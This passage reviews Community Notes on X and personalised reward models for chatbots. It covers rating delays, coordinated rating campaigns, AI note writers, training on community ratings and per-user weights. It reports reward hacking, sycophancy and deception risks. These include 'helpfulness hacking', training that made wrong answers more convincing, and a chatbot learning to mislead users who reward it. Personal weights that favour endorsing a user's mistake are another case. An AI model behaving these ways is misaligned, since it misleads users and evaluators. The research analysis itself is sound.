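More recent studies also find that notes work once they appear. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

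However, a note can't undo earlier reposts. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the rest by 46% reduces the total by only 9%. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission by the non-profit research organisation ISD, reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and its note, while most views come in the first hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10% of the widely shared false claims in ISD's sample received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

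Most notes never appear. Selvam and colleagues report that X was showing 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025. Raters had rejected 4.0%, and the other 88.1% were still labelled "needs more ratings". *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) puts the share shown at around 10% and says it is declining. In the three days before the 2024 American election, fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached helpful status, according to Poynter (2024).

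Not every hidden note is a loss, since several people may write notes on the same post, and some posts don't need one. The label is also misleading for many undecided notes. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, in effect the minimum for being shown. The other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement. Recruiting more raters would help the notes that lack ratings, but not necessarily those on which the two sides disagree.

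Showing a note can also undermine it. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* finds that ratings can become more polarised once a note is displayed, and a good note may then disappear. This is another feedback loop, like those in recommender systems.

### Coordinated rating

Groups can also organise to make a note lose its helpful status. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and reached helpful status in about three hours. Shadow of Ezra, the account that posted the claim, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about 24 hours later the note had lost its status. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, since a displayed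 note can lose support without any campaign.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated notes and raters, so they knew which notes were really helpful. The algorithm held back a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. In the worst scenarios, with high levels of bias or manipulation, it published almost none of them, and most of the notes it did publish were unhelpful. The simulation described each rater's bias by a single number, just as the algorithm does, so the algorithm should have passed this basic test. The simulation doesn't show how common such conditions are on X.

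Pushing a bad note up should be harder than bringing a good one down, because it takes apparent support from both sides. Selvam and colleagues, from Stanford University and X, used real notes and ratings to calculate whether a coordinated group could fake that support. They found that fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes (those scoring below the median) over the threshold. They didn't manipulate anything on the live site, and they tested only the matrix factorisation, without X's other safeguards. The figure therefore describes a weakness in the core algorithm, not the share of notes that people manipulate in practice.

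X had added a further safeguard before the study came out. Contributors usually choose which notes to rate, so a group can all choose to rate the same one. But X also asks some contributors to rate a note, and a group can't easily control whom X asks. The safeguard calculates a second score only from these requested ratings. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, X doesn't show the note. For example, a note might score 0.45 on all its ratings but only 0.15 on the requested ones, which would suggest that its support came from people who had sought it out. The ratings of random songs on Yahoo's radio service served a similar purpose.

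Other safeguards check for accounts with suspiciously similar ratings and recalculate scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. Each extra condition may also delay or block good notes, which already appear late.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers connect AI programs that write notes, though people still do all the rating. By September 2026, the number of notes reaching helpful status each day had risen by 86%, an increase that Miller and colleagues attribute partly to the AI writers.

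The largest of these programs is X's own Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed. Of the posts with a visible note, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human ones. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, has reported that eight AI bots write half of X's notes.

How much a program may write depends on how raters receive its notes. X calculates

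hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / all notes

leaving out notes with fewer than ten ratings unless they have reached a verdict. If X shows 15 of a program's last 100 notes and raters reject 5, the hit rate is 10% and the program may submit 50 notes a day. If X shows 25 and raters reject 5, the hit rate is 20% and the limit rises to 500. Doubling the hit rate therefore allows ten times as many notes, a strong incentive to write what raters approve of.

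The Community Writer uses predictions of that approval at several stages. One model picks posts on which a note is likely to succeed. Two versions of xAI's Grok, one with extra training on Community Notes data, then write up to three drafts each. A classifier that predicts helpfulness selects the best draft from each version, and further filters reject weak drafts. After submission, another model tracks the ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to pass. This is best-of-N selection with more stages. It makes good use of raters' time, since the program's notes received only 22% of all ratings but made up more than half of the visible notes.

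Part of this efficiency comes from choosing favourable subjects. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, the researcher Renée DiResta describes how she built a note writer for election rumours. Because it needed successful notes to keep its quota, she had it write about health as well. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the cause of body odour, did well, but those explaining that COVID vaccines are safe, or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer, were received very negatively.

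An independent test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), suggests that AI notes can compete with human ones, but not that they are better. In the test, 13.1% of an AI writer's notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of human notes. But the AI writer had a higher success rate than 85% of human writers, presumably because a minority of people write many of the successful notes. Raters also rejected AI notes less often than human ones. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises.

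### Training on the community's verdict

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training AI note writers directly on the community's ratings. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would judge a draft note, instead of pooling everyone's choices. A program would calculate the note's intercept from these predicted ratings, and training would reward the writer for raising it.

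This reward would account for disagreement between the two sides, so a writer couldn't score well by pleasing only one, but it could still learn to please both. Suppose an accurate, direct note would win 90% approval on one side and 40% on the other. The simplified model averages the two, giving a score of 0.65. A vaguer note that leaves out the most uncomfortable fact might win 75% on each side and score 0.75. A polished note with a mistake that neither side notices might win 80% on each side and score 0.80. Training would therefore favour the mistaken note most and the accurate, direct one least.

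Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes whether or not they are accurate. They add that better models could also assemble convincing evidence for false claims. Wen and colleagues similarly found that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing to hurried evaluators. Li and colleagues also expect a model trained only on the predicted score to settle into a bland, inoffensive style.

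Li and colleagues suggest rewarding new approaches as well as high scores, to avoid blandness. To help raters spot mistakes, two AI systems could debate a note before people judge it, with one criticising the note and the other defending it. The proposal gives no results for either idea. They also worry that AI notes could overwhelm the raters and discourage human writers. The Community Writer's modest share of ratings offers some reassurance that raters won't be overwhelmed, but it doesn't show whether human writers will stay.

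X has also started to collect more detailed feedback. In February 2026 it began testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI drafts a note at a user's request and contributors improve it through ratings and suggestions, according to Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes*. Contributors can use suggestions to explain what is wrong with a draft, which they can't do with ratings alone. The article also points out that Grok has spread false information.

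### Does agreement across a divide track truth?

Requiring agreement from both sides should rarely let through mistakes that only one side is inclined to make, because the other side will often reject them. Suppose an accurate but politically awkward note has a 90% chance of approval from the side it helps and a 30% chance from the other. For an inaccurate note, the chances are 70% and 5%. If the two sides judge independently, 27% of the accurate notes pass and 3.5% of the inaccurate ones do. If writers propose equal numbers of both, 89% of the notes that pass are accurate. The requirement also keeps 73% of the accurate notes from appearing.

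The evidence roughly fits this pattern. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate. Both subjects are contested, so bridging works on more than trivial topics. But the figure doesn't show how many accurate notes the system held back.

DiResta's account suggests that Community Notes holds back many notes on partisan subjects. She looked at more than a hundred notes on widely shared posts falsely claiming that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. About 2% had reached helpful status when she checked. She also cites a July 2026 study in *Science Advances* of 1.9 million notes in 13 countries, which found that the system struggled to show corrections on polarising subjects and attributed this to the algorithm's design. In 2022, Wojcik and colleagues warned that an algorithm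 requiring agreement between parties might fail where the parties are furthest apart, though at the time they were seeing good notes on contentious subjects.

Bridging also doesn't protect against mistakes that both sides share. If an inaccurate note has a 60% chance of convincing each side, it passes 36% of the time, more often than the accurate but awkward note in the example. This could happen with a technical subject that few raters have expertise in, or with a claim that nearly everyone on X believes. The model also has only one factor, so it bridges only the main divide in the ratings. A note could win support from the left and the right while misrepresenting a small country that has few raters. More factors might capture such divisions, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm could then bridge differences that have little to do with viewpoint, such as taste in humour or writing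 style.

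## Reward models fitted to each user

Community Notes estimates each rater's viewpoint so that it can discount one-sided support, and everyone sees the same notes. Collaborative filtering is more often used to give each person a different ranking. Since 2024, several research groups have used it this way to train language models.

Netflix could learn a film's factors from the many customers who had rated it. A chatbot's answers are nearly all new, so they have no earlier ratings to learn from. The researchers therefore use a network that computes an answer's factors, which they call features, from the prompt and the answer.

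### Several scores and a list of weights

An ordinary reward model gives an answer one score. The shared network gives it several, and each user has a short list of weights that combines them:

reward for the user = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that user's choices:

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(user's reward for A − user's reward for B)

Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth. Nora's weights on them are 0.8 and 0.2, and Sam's are 0.4 and 0.6.

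| | Brevity | Warmth | Nora's reward | Sam's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Answer B | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Nora has a 77% chance of preferring A, and Sam has a 40% chance. A single reward model fitted equally to both users would predict a 58% chance and rank A first for each.

In practice the features have no names. Training finds them together with the raters' weights, as matrix factorisation does for films. For a new user, developers freeze the network and fit only that person's weights, which is ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns. The fitted model can then adapt a chatbot's answers to that user without retraining the chatbot, for example by picking the best of several drafts.

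### What the first tests reported

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. It learns the features on top of an existing reward model. The table compares how LoRe and a single reward model fitted to everyone performed on users who had supplied no training data.

| Data | New users | Comparisons from each | Accuracy, single model | Accuracy, LoRe |
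|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 1,000 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, paid workers | 20 | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, participants from 75 countries | 643 | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe also beat two earlier personalised methods on all three datasets. The remarkable PRISM result, in which four comparisons per person seem to add ten points, is probably wrong.

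Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code released with LoRe formatted the chosen answers as plain text and the rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. After they corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. (The 98% comes from the released code, so it isn't the same measurement as the 71% in the table.) They add that, according to private correspondence with LoRe's developers, the bug had affected the published results. It isn't clear how far it affected the other two datasets.

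A related method produced a smaller gain. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) shared part of the adjustments to a reward model's weights across users. Their method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly on the Reddit summaries, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) propose Reward Feature Models in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. These models have the same structure as LoRe but allow negative weights, so a user can dislike a feature. The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on about 61,000 pairs of answers judged by simulated raters. Each rater liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and the model had to learn these properties from the raters' choices.

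After ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, a reward model fitted to each user predicted about 70% of their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. The simulated users had firm views about adverbs, which few real people have. With 30 comparisons from each user, the fitted model also chose better answers from up to 40 drafts than an ordinary reward model did, as scored by the simulated users.

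In a more realistic test, eight or ten public reward models trained on real people's preferences stood in for users. Given 50 comparisons from a stand-in left out of training, the method usually matched or beat a single shared reward model. However, Barreto and colleagues kept only the examples on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so personalisation would help less on ordinary prompts.

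### More raters or more answers from each

The same researchers prove a bound that separates the value of more raters from the value of more comparisons per rater. Take a fixed reward model that can distinguish between users, and let its error be the difference between its average loss on the training data and its average loss over all users, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With m raters and n comparisons from each, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

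error ≤ (1 / 3m) × [g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (within / n + between))]

where g = log(2/δ). "Within" is the variance of the loss among one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. "Between" is the variance of the average loss from one rater to another. Only the first is divided by n, so asking the same people more questions can't reduce the second.

Suppose the variances are 0.09 within raters and 0.01 between them, and δ is 0.05:

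| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.009 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons from the same hundred people barely lowers the bound, while spreading the original 10,000 comparisons over a thousand people cuts it by more than two thirds.

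The bound favours one comparison per rater, but only for a reward model that is already fixed. Training the model requires many raters and several comparisons from each, as in Community Alignment, because one comparison gives very little information about a rater's own weights.

### Do real users' weights carry information?

Eldagla and colleagues used that dataset and PRISM to test whether personal weights improve predictions. They split each user's weights into a part shared by all users and a personal deviation, then set all the deviations to zero to see what personalisation contributes.

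The personal part of the model contributed almost nothing. On 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared part predicted about 67% of choices correctly, three percentage points better than the original reward model. Adding the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For 60 new users, personal weights fitted to 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons never did better than the shared weights. On both datasets, one user's weights predicted another user's choices about as well as the other user's own weights did.

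The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues split PRISM's users into two groups and planted opposite preferences in the data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that were weaker or encoded differently.

A possible reason for this is that training on pooled choices does not produce features that capture how users differ. When Barreto and colleagues fitted only the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user, it did no better than without personalisation. Eldagla and colleagues also used frozen features from an ordinary reward model, and they planted their artificial preferences directly in those features. A model might capture real tastes better if the whole network learned from data that identified the raters.

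People's disagreements also may not reflect stable tastes. Someone may want a religious answer about grief and a secular one about productivity. Community Alignment shows that people disagree about particular prompts, but personal weights help only if a person's choices on some prompts predict their choices on others.

### Choosing questions for a new user

New users present a version of the cold-start problem, because the system has no data about them. Active learning can help by selecting more informative pairs of answers for them to compare. Suppose a user has compared ten pairs that differed by one unit in brevity and not at all in warmth. These comparisons give a fair estimate of the weight the user puts on brevity but no information about the weight on warmth, so the next pair should differ in warmth.

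Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, turn this into a rule. In this simple example, the information about each feature is the sum of P × (1 − P) × difference² over the questions so far, plus a small constant from the regularisation penalty. The uncertainty about a pair that differs by one unit in a single feature is proportional to 1/√information. If each of the ten choices was close to even, together they give 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 units of information about brevity. With a constant of 0.1, the uncertainty is 0.62 for brevity and 3.16 for warmth. One question about warmth would reduce the uncertainty for warmth to about 1.7.

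In a test with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, learned their weights from 15 comparisons each, and then showed them 15 more pairs. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Such evidence from real people is rare, but the study did not compare the personalised answers with answers tailored to someone else, so part of the gain may come from changes that most of the volunteers would have liked.

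Systems can also ask users about their preferences directly. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people who ask how to treat lower back pain. A physiotherapist wants anatomical detail and a patient wants plain instructions, but neither is likely to say so. Their system first learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. For instance, someone who wants detailed explanations often wants worked examples too. The system then asks a new user five questions and infers the user's other preferences.

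On medical, mathematical and everyday reasoning tasks, its answers matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Most of the gain came from knowing which preferences tend to occur together. Adapting each question to earlier replies saved about one more question per conversation.

All these users were simulated, which carries risks. When the researchers made the simulated users more talkative, the reinforcement-learning system began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator responded as if the user had made them.

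### Users unlike the raters

A user's weights can only combine features that the network has learned. Suppose it has learned only brevity and warmth, and a blind user needs answers that make sense when software reads them aloud. No weighting of brevity and warmth can express this need, so further comparisons from that user won't help. The network has to be trained on data from other people who share it.

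In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) imagine a chatbot that learns from college students and then serves preschool children. If a child asks what a star is, it may describe a sphere of plasma when the child needs to hear about a giant glowing ball like the Sun. They propose calculating the weights from known traits such as age and education, so that the system can adapt before the child has compared any answers. To reduce the risk of misjudging what unfamiliar users need, they rank answers by a cautious estimate of the reward.

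If all the raters were students, a model that predicts preferences from traits such as age learns little about what a five-year-old wants. People of the same age and education may also have quite different tastes, which Bose and colleagues give as a reason for LoRe to learn weights from each person's choices instead.

### When the user is wrong

Personal weights suit matters of taste, but the comparisons don't show whether a choice reflects taste or belief. A user who picks an answer because it repeats a medical myth provides the same kind of data as one who picks an answer because it is short.

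Suppose the features include accuracy and agreement with the user. A correction scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement, and an answer that endorses the user's mistake scores 0 and 1. With shared weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.3 on agreement, the correction leads by 0.7. A user who has often chosen agreeable answers might have weights of 0.5 and 1.2, which put the endorsement ahead by 0.7. If the base model gives both answers equally often, a model optimised with β = 3 produces the endorsement 11% of the time with the shared weights and 89% with the personal ones.

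Pooling ratings gives some protection against one rater's mistake, because other raters may not share it, but personal weights remove that protection. They also mean that the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, which is when Shapira and colleagues expect shared mistakes to matter most. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot could learn to mislead only the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. Personal weights would give a system direct information about which users reward this behaviour.

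These studies count a prediction as correct when it matches the user's choice, even if the user chose the false answer, so their accuracy figures wouldn't reveal such a problem.

### Limits on what a user can change

Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety, helpfulness and factuality, though they didn't test this. For these features to act as a limit, their weights would have to be the same for everyone:

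reward for the user = shared weights × agreed features + personal weights × other features

Fixing the weight on accuracy may not be enough. If it is fixed at 1 but a user's weight on agreement can reach 1.2, the endorsement still scores higher. Developers would have to cap the weight on agreement below 1 or leave agreement out of the part of the model fitted to each user.

To do so, they must know which features represent agreement, and learned features are hard to identify. Eldagla and colleagues located each concept as a direction inside a reward model by comparing texts that a language model had written to show more or less of it. When a second language model wrote texts from the same prompts, the new direction for repetition had a cosine similarity of only −0.25 with the first, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

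Another option is to penalise personal deviations from the shared weights. Eldagla and colleagues' method already does this, but the penalty would suppress a harmless liking for short answers as much as a liking for flattery. Developers could instead check every draft for accuracy and safety first, and use the personal reward only to choose among the drafts that pass. A user who is mistaken could then get a shorter or warmer correction, but not agreement, as long as the check rejects drafts that endorse the mistake.

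### Memory and profiles in deployed assistants

Most of the known personalisation in deployed assistants works through text. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations and lets users choose a personality, and many chatbots place a profile of the user in the prompt. This does not require a separate reward model for each user, and users can correct a written profile more easily than a list of unnamed weights.

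A user's written instructions may capture less of what they want than a few comparisons between answers. Participants in PRISM had written their own instructions for a chatbot. In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, answers that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9% of the time, while answers based on five comparisons beat them 76.7% of the time. Language models stood in for the participants as judges, so the difference might not hold for real users.

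Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a one-paragraph profile also raised inappropriate agreement, by about seven percentage points. They suggest leaving the profile out of factual questions, which removes its influence on those answers. But if a developer trained a model on personal reward weights, turning the weights off later wouldn't undo their effect.
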